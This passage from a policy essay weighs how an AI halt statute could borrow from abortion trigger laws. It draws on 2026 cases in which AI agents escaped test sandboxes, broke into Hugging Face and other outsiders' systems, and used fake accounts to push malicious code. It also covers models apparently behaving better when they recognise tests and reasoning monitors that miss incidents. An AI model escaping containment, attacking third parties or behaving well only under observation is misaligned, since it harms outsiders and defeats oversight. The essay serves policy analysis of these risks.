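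If the halt comes first, nobody has to recognize the danger in time. The halt continues when testers can't tell how dangerous a model is, whereas under the conditional treaty training would continue. But governments would have to accept the burden of a halt immediately, while they could vote for a dormant one without closing any laboratories. Which design is better depends largely on whether tests would give a clear warning before a model became uncontrollable. Anthropic wrote thresholds for its own models and then struggled to tell whether the models had crossed them, which suggests that the warning might not be clear.

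In the United States, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, offered Congress a model bill with emergency powers. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) also included permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring and a new government office. A critic had written that the emergency powers would last six months, but the group's director, Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Officials could therefore act quickly, subject to a later check that the abortion trigger laws lacked once they took effect. The group's *Model Legislation* page lists an April 2025 successor that centers on testing requirements.

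### The start date that the EU considered

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to show compliance were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains.

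On 19 November 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed tying the start of the duties to the standards. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission would confirm that standards, common specifications or its own guidelines were available. The Annex III duties would start six months after that confirmation, and the Annex I duties twelve months after it. Without confirmation, the Annex III duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027.

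This was a certification with a delay period, plus a backstop that none of the abortion laws had. An Arkansas official who refused to certify might have kept the ban dormant for years, but the Commission could have stalled only until December 2027. The Commission also had some control over its own triggering event, because it could publish the guidelines whose availability it would then confirm. By contrast, the Mississippi attorney general's office had asked the justices to overrule *Roe*, but only they could do so.

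In June 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted fixed dates instead, according to the leasing industry's trade body, Leaseurope. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the Annex III duties. That was also the backstop in the proposal, so dropping the condition removed only the chance of an earlier start. The duties would have begun in mid-2027 if the Commission had confirmed at the end of 2026 that the standards were ready.

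Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the duties were postponed so that companies would have the standards first. That reason would have supported the conditional version equally well. Lawmakers probably preferred a fixed date because it let companies plan. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* had pointed out that, under the conditional version, the Commission could bring the duties into force much sooner than the backstop date, so a company might have had only six months' notice. Lawmakers chose a fixed date even though the publication of a standard is about as easy to verify as any condition in AI policy.

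Lawmakers finished on 29 June, about five weeks before the original duties would have begun. CADE warned that if the talks ran past 2 August, regulators might pursue companies for breaches that lawmakers later excused.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model exceeded a stated capability level, such as the ability to help someone create a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, or stop if they were not ready. The original wording, which PC Gamer quoted, "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

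The safeguards part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked in May 2025, when the company activated stricter safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. But Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause regardless of what competitors do.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. The company also found little interest in Washington in safety rules. Finally, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that later models would need, and the research organization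 RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Competition was the main reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

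The ambiguity, though real, is a poor reason to give up the pause. Anthropic had applied the safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could have kept doing so. Competition is a stronger argument, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it concedes in its new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company withdrew the commitment before the condition was met, much as Illinois repealed its abortion declaration when the fall of *Roe* began to look likely.

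Illinois needed majorities in two chambers and a governor's signature to repeal its trigger law. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting a separate trust. So the people the promise to pause was meant to restrain could remove it. Semafor reported that a board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind, and a promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when the people who made it change theirs.

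According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Some thought that AI companies' safety commitments no longer deserved any trust. In Anthropic's defense, it announced the change openly. It wrote that it could instead have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, which would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

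### What remains of the commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Version 3.0 set out two scenarios, both involving a "highly capable" model, in which Anthropic will delay development. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, and it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and it will delay until it can too.

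Neither scenario covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy and may well be the most dangerous one. Both conditions also depend on what rivals are doing in private, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. The commitment could stay dormant however dangerous the models become. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it chooses, but that is closer to the discretion that "may" gives Wyoming's governor than to a promise.

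The phrase "highly capable" is also open to argument. For AI research, the test is whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Within weeks, Anthropic had to specify that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, since readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit METR examined the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Both sides in a dispute over whether a model had crossed the threshold could cite this estimate, because it resembles the threshold but uses a different baseline and a narrower set of tasks.

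### A delay without a condition and a law with one

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well its models act on human values and intentions. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

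This is some evidence that one company can slow down alone, though six weeks is a short test. Amodei noted that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The shares closed almost 16% higher that day, so investors did not seem to mind, but one day's trading is a poor guide to what a long pause would cost.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined federal legislation instead. One part would be close to an AI halt statute. According to ABC News, it would bar companies from training or releasing a model that crosses set capability levels unless its safety and security have improved to match. Government agencies or organizations they license would carry out mandatory tests.

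Another part would limit how fast AI can help to build better AI. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait resembles the delay period in an abortion trigger law, except that it would start again with each big advance and would not depend on anyone finding a danger. A developer could perhaps avoid it by splitting one big advance into several small ones, so the law would have to define "significantly more powerful" carefully.

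Some critics wanted much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) said that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international deal. Twelve days before the announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself.

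The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

### Federal preemption and a state halt law

Amodei also wanted a federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Supporters of federal preemption, by contrast, want federal law to override state law on the same subject. In 2025 they tried to block state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones.

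A more moderate version followed on 4 June 2026 in a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the three-year freeze would apply to state laws related to AI development. In exchange, the largest developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported.

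Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, which also describes an executive order against state AI laws and a court fight over Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the main objection to overriding state laws without Congress. EPIC is broadly right, because overriding a state law normally takes an act of Congress or an agency rule authorized by Congress, though a president can still order lawsuits against the states.

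The state laws most exposed to a freeze are about disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that laws in California and New York, and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, mainly require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A freeze on state laws about AI development would presumably also cover a state law halting that development.

If Congress enacted a freeze on state AI laws, a state legislature that wanted a halt could closely copy the abortion design by passing a ban immediately and having it take effect when federal law again allowed states to enforce it. Indianapolis's dormant ordinance on assault weapons already works this way. Nobody would have to judge how dangerous AI had become, because the condition would concern only the state's power to enforce the ban. But the old dispute over whether a partial event meets the condition would return if Congress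 narrowed the freeze instead of letting it expire after three years. Officials would then have to decide whether preemption had ended.

The legislature could probably pass such a law during the freeze. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that Congress cannot forbid state legislatures to enact laws. A freeze would therefore have to work by overriding laws that states are enforcing, and states do not enforce a law while it is dormant.

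As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a freeze, so a state does not need to wait. Its legislature could enact a halt with an ordinary start date and defend it in court. If Congress later overrode the halt for three years, the halt would probably become enforceable again afterwards, even without a trigger in its text, as the pre-*Roe* bans did.

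## What the record implies for each clause of an AI halt statute

The abortion laws were triggered by a Supreme Court ruling, which is public, has a date and settles the question for every other court. Signs that an AI system is escaping human control are technical, experts dispute them, and the company that built the system often holds most of the records. Legislators drafting an AI halt statute therefore have to decide how anyone will find out that the triggering event has happened.

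The incidents of summer 2026 give some idea of how difficult that is. On 11 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July (Bailey 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*), but the public learned only on 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had already seen models reach the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that the evaluation continued despite an alert in June.

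On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 test records had missed.

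In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. It used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs and found no resulting real-world harm. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

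*Dobbs* had two dates that drafters could confuse, that of the opinion and that of the judgment. The Hugging Face incident has at least five, from the first warning in May to 26 August, when OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that even then OpenAI had left some facts undisclosed.

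The drafting options for each clause of a halt statute are inferences from the abortion record and these incidents. No court or legislature has endorsed them.

### Defining the event

The abortion triggers were weakest where they depended on a matter of degree. Louisiana's ban applied if the Court reversed *Roe* "in whole or in part", and after a partial ruling lawyers would have argued over how much was enough. "Loss of control" is also a matter of degree. A model can leave its test environment without accessing anyone else's computers, or attack an outsider through a connection its operators deliberately gave it.

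A legislature could avoid some of this by naming a specific incident, such as a model breaking into a computer system that belongs to someone else. An incident happens on a date and usually leaves records, and there may be a victim who can report it, as Hugging Face did. But the law would then stay dormant until something had gone wrong. Legislators could refer to an outside register of incidents instead of writing their own definition, but existing registers are not built for this. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the breach as an AI incident, but the entry's summary is labeled "AI generated" and has a note that it does not represent the organization's official views.

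The trigger could instead be a test result, which can come before anyone is hurt. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The drawback is that there is no agreed way yet to measure such behavior. AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" because they have to establish what a model will do given the opportunity, which is harder than finding out what it can do.

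Whether a developer crosses a halt threshold can depend on which test the statute uses. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises for AISI. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two newer Claude models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or less. Anthropic ran its own simulation, an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the two newer models about 30%. The exercises differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But a statute that halted developers at 10% would have halted Anthropic over Opus 5 under Anthropic's test and not under AISI's.

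Models that recognize tests make scores even less reliable. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test only 2% of the time. Later Claude models mentioned this much more often and also attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at spotting the test. Anthropic thinks changes in training are responsible, and it found that adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. OpenAI's November 2026 system card (safety document) for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, its score can stay below the threshold no matter how it behaves elsewhere. A trigger based on that score would become less reliable as models became more capable.

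Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. OpenAI could therefore argue that the model attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could get hurt. AISI's researchers answer that the attacks were still outside the instructions. It seems better for a statute to trigger a halt after an incident and to treat a bad test score as a reason to order an inspection.

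### The certifier and the default if nobody acts

Six of the abortion laws did not provide for what would happen if an official refused to certify, but nearly all the officials in 2022 were willing to do so. An official who has to halt a large company's main project may be unwilling to act.

A single public body would give everyone the same answer, and the proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would rely on AI safety institutes in this way. But such a body depends on developers for records. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office after the summer's incidents, and that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. An institute can also have a stake in the answer. AISI designed the July test, deliberately left the internet connection open, and acknowledged that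 its choices had partly enabled the behavior. If it had also been the certifier, it would have been ruling on an incident in its own test.

Missouri's law, which let any one of three certifiers start the ban, suggests a way around both problems. A halt statute could let either a public body or an independent reviewer certify the event. METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, also agreed to investigate the company's four incidents, with access to test records and staff. The drawback, as in Missouri, is that the more eager certifier decides. A private reviewer may also be reluctant to offend the company that gives it access. METR's initial agreement with Anthropic ran for eight weeks and could continue only if both sides agreed.

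Whoever certifies the event needs the legal power to demand records. Anthropic missed one of its own incidents while looking for them, and an outsider without access would not have known what to ask for.

The certifier also needs a deadline. Wyoming's attorney general had 30 days to report, but its governor had no time limit. European regulators have moved more slowly than Wyoming's officials did. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its requests in October. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and a decision on formal investigations could slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

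If the official does not respond by the deadline, the statute can either start the halt or drop the matter. Starting the halt prevents the official from defeating the law by doing nothing, but people could then flood the office with weak reports and trigger a halt based on a report nobody had examined. Dropping the matter protects developers from this, but lets an official under industry pressure block a halt by waiting. The halt seems the better default when the developer filed the report itself, since it has already conceded the facts. For anyone else's report, the default should probably be no halt.

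### How long to wait before the halt begins

Kentucky's immediate ban and the older ban in Texas both disrupted plans that people had made while they were legal. An AI halt would similarly disrupt the plans of customers who rely on a model.

A developer can do far more than a clinic could in the interval before a ban or halt takes effect. It can add computers to a training run to finish it early, or move a copy of an unfinished model abroad. An immediate stop prevents most of this and is technically easy. AISI ended every run of its July evaluation within an hour of the first alert. If the stop applies only to training, customers can keep using existing models. The drawback is that a developer halted by mistake loses time that its rivals may not lose.

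A fixed delay of perhaps ten days would let a court examine the finding before it takes effect. The statute could forbid developers to add computing power to existing runs during the delay, but somebody would have to check that they complied. The delay would also allow ten more days of the training that the legislature considers dangerous. The added risk is small if a typical run lasts months, but much larger if the model is nearly finished.

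### Research exemptions and other conflicting laws

Louisiana's drafters wrote overlapping bans without a clause to set which one takes precedence. Drafters of AI statutes also have to worry about conduct that no law covers. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and the summer's incidents all happened in tests. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the German think tank cep, argues that the breach probably falls outside the act's reporting rules, because the act exempts pre-market testing and the reporting duty concerns products on the market.

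According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's argument is strongest for models that a company already sells, since the company must assess their risks anyway. It is weaker for the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. Until the Commission or a court decides, a developer cannot be sure whether the act covers a dangerous experiment that never leads to a product.

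A halt statute could override all other permissions, including research exemptions. It would apply in the laboratories where the incidents happened, but it might also stop the experiments that uncover dangerous behavior. AISI learned how Mythos 5 would behave by running it with its safeguards off. If the statute instead exempted safety research, developers would have a reason to describe ordinary training as research. The exemption would be hardest to abuse if it covered only tests of existing models.

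A legislature could also easily repeat Louisiana's mistake if it passed a second halt before the first was triggered. The later statute should specify which halt and which penalty apply to a training run that meets both definitions.

### Court review

Louisiana's bans started and stopped for six weeks, mostly for procedural reasons. A training halt that did the same would be expensive for the developer and give the public little protection. In Kentucky, by contrast, the problem was that the courts never reached a final decision on the delegation objection.

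A legislature could name one court and require it to rule before the halt begins. This would settle the matter early, but judges would have to weigh unfamiliar technical evidence, some of it secret, within days. The statute would also need another default in case they missed the deadline. The legislature could instead let the halt begin first and the developer sue afterwards. This protects the public if the finding is right, but if it is wrong, the developer might wait years for relief, as Utah has since a judge blocked its abortion ban.

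How well courts can review a trigger finding depends largely on how the statute words the triggering event. North Dakota's judge could check the attorney general's early certification against a court docket. Judges could check a finding that a model entered an outsider's system in much the same way, using logs and witnesses, but they could not do this for a finding that AI has come "too close" to escaping control.

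Legislators should also decide whether the halt survives if a court strikes down the trigger, a question that Kentucky's courts never had to answer.

### Keeping the text current

Flaws in the dormant abortion bans went unnoticed for years, and definitions of dangerous AI go out of date much sooner. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists how the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons have changed since the previous report. AISI blamed its July incident partly on having accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and not reconsidering quickly enough as the models improved.

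One remedy is to make the statute expire every two years unless the legislature renews it, although opponents could then end it by blocking a single vote, possibly just before the law was needed. The other is to let an agency update the technical definitions. An agency can act faster than a legislature, but the delegation objection would be much stronger than it was against the abortion laws, because the agency would be writing part of what the halt forbids. Federal courts would probably accept this delegation if Congress supplied a clear standard, but some state courts might not.

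Under either design, officials could take the cheaper precaution of applying the trigger on paper to the latest incidents each year and reporting whether the halt would have begun.

### Lifting the halt

The abortion trigger laws specified how a ban would begin but left its end to later political decisions. Missouri's clinics could not reopen immediately after the 2024 vote because the old rules were still in the code. A halt statute should therefore specify which rules expire when the halt ends, including any that agencies issued to enforce the halt.

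If a halt ends on a fixed date, perhaps after six months, everyone can plan for it and nobody has to prove that a model is safe. But the danger may remain when the halt ends, and a developer can just wait for that date. If the halt lasts until an official certifies that the danger has passed, its length depends on the danger that justified it. But the official could extend the halt indefinitely by doing nothing, as Wyoming's governor could have left the state's abortion ban dormant.

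Test scores are likely to be even weaker evidence for lifting a halt than for starting one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model has noticed that its surroundings are simulated. Good behavior is less informative, because a model that has recognized the test may behave differently elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 attacked no outsiders in their simulations, but they could not rule out that this was because it recognized the simulations. They do not discuss halts, so the comparison between lifting and starting one is an inference from their results.

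Inspectors can check containment more easily than they can check a model's tendencies. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. A halt that followed a break-in could end when inspectors confirmed that the developer had isolated its test environments and installed live monitoring. These measures would not change the model's tendencies, so they are a reasonable condition for resuming work on similar models but a weak one for much more capable models.

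### A model clause and the events of 2026

The following clause is illustrative. It uses an incident as the trigger, one public body as the certifier and a fixed delay.

> 1. A triggering event occurs when a covered AI model gains access to an outsider's computer system without the owner's permission, unless a person instructed the model to enter that system.
> 2. An event during research or testing counts. The model's statements about whether its surroundings are real do not matter.
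> 3. Whoever was running the model must report the event to the Office within 3 days of discovering it.
> 4. The Office must publish a decision within 14 days of receiving a report. If it does not, and the report came from the model's developer, the event counts as confirmed.
> 5. On the tenth day after confirmation, the developer must stop training covered models until the halt ends under section 6.

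The rest of the act would define "covered" by the computing power used in training, and "outsider" as anyone other than the developer or the organization running the model. Suppose the clause had been in force since 1 January 2026 and had applied to all the incidents, wherever they happened.

The Hugging Face breach meets section 1. Counting from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, the Office would have had until 4 August to decide, and the halt would have begun by 14 August, 34 days after the breach. The halt might have begun earlier, depending on when OpenAI discovered its models' role. The Office would have based its finding on Hugging Face's account of the break-in and OpenAI's account of its cause. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the Office might have known that an event had occurred without knowing whom to halt.

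OpenAI could have contested the finding by arguing that a person had instructed the agents, since its staff had set them a cybersecurity test and they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. That argument should fail, because nobody told them to break in. The company could not have claimed a research exemption, because section 2 rules one out.

The 30 July disclosure of Anthropic's first three incidents would have led to a decision by 13 August and a halt by 23 August, both based almost entirely on the company's own account. The January incident would have become known only in August, because the three-day reporting deadline runs from discovery.

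Anthropic's best defense in July would have been that Claude believed its targets were part of a simulation. Section 2 makes that belief irrelevant, and later events support this rule. Anthropic has since written that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic would have had a better argument about one model, Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It could have said that a person had instructed the model to enter a system belonging to a company of that name. The instruction plainly concerned a simulated system, but section 1 should state that an instruction counts only if it identifies the real system.

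AISI's test exposes a larger weakness: the clause would probably not have applied to an incident that AISI described as the clearest real-world case it had seen of risks from autonomy and deception. The most serious attempts failed, so Mythos 5 probably did not gain access to anyone's system. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the model's actions broke its terms of service, and opening an account in breach of those terms is arguably access without permission. But anyone can open a GitHub account, so a judge would probably hesitate to call that a break-in.

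Other wordings of section 1 would have covered different incidents.

| Wording of the event | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model leaves its test environment | Yes, from late May | Disputable, because the connection was open by mistake | No, because AISI allowed internet access |
| Model gains access to an outsider's system | Yes, on 11 July | Yes, first in January | Probably not |
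| Model tries to gain access to an outsider's system | Yes, by 11 July | Yes, first in January | Yes, between 25 and 28 July |

Only the version that includes attempts clearly covers all three. Under it, AISI's discovery on 28 July would have led to a report by 31 July, a decision by 14 August and a halt by 24 August. The report would have come from a government institute instead of the developer. Section 4 confirms an event by default only when the developer reports it, so the Office would have had to make a decision.

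Anthropic would have had more arguments in its defense here than in its own incidents. AISI had switched off the safeguards, and the configurations it tested were not commercially available. Errors in some of the tasks led the model to wrongly conclude that it could solve them only by exceeding the permitted scope. Nobody had told the model to stay off the internet. AISI counters that the model behaved this way in some runs even when it had the instructions it needed.

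Later experiments also weaken the defense that the model was confused. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from and replayed the task in simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

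But attempts seem to be common. In AISI's simulations, six of the eight models tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider. A clause that covers attempts might halt most leading developers soon after it passed. In that case, legislators would do better to pass an immediate halt and defend it openly.

If the clause had covered any model that left its test environment, OpenAI's discovery in late May would have started a halt before the end of June. But a training halt would not have prevented the July breach, because models that already existed carried it out during a test. A legislature that wants to prevent such incidents also has to restrict how developers run existing models.

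### Whether the comparison is too weak

The abortion trigger laws are a weak guide to one part of an AI halt statute, the definition of the triggering event. All thirteen depended on the same court's answer to a legal question, and the clinics had no control over the evidence. The trade law of 1810 is a closer precedent because it depended on a disputed fact about French conduct.

But most of the trouble in 2022 came after everyone agreed that *Roe* had been overturned. Lawyers still disagreed about start dates, Louisiana doctors could not tell which penalties applied, and hospitals found the medical provisions hard to use. A halt statute would need clauses on the same subjects, and drafters could make the same mistakes whatever event triggered the statute. Those mistakes would be harder to correct quickly if the event was uncertain.

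### Racing to train before the halt

Another objection is that a dormant halt would encourage the conduct it is meant to stop. Developers would have a reason to finish their most capable models before the halt began, and each new warning sign would make them hurry more. People can also stock up on abortion pills before a ban takes effect, but doing so doesn't endanger the public the way a rushed AI model might.

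To discourage developers from rushing to train models before a halt takes effect, the statute can cover training already under way, so that starting early gains them little. It could also forbid them to use, during the halt, any model finished after the statute passed. Customers would then lose products they had come to rely on, which is a serious drawback, but developers would gain much less from racing. Developers are already racing without a statute, and we can't tell from the abortion record how much a dormant halt would add to that race, because clinics could not provide future patients' abortions before the bans took effect.

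An incident trigger also gives developers some influence over whether the halt takes effect. They can isolate their test environments, for example, whereas abortion clinics could do nothing to keep *Roe* from being overturned. If a halt applies only to the developer whose model caused the incident, a company that rushes increases its own risk of being stopped. Its rivals would continue, however, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. An industry-wide halt would address that concern, but it would also stop careful companies because of incidents that careless ones caused.

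Under either version, developers would also be tempted not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its January incident through a voluntary search and then widened the search to about 481 million records. Under the model clause, any such search could halt a company's training for months. A legislature could require regular searches by outside reviewers and set a much shorter halt for incidents that developers report themselves. Developers would still decide which records to keep, so the statute would have to regulate that too.
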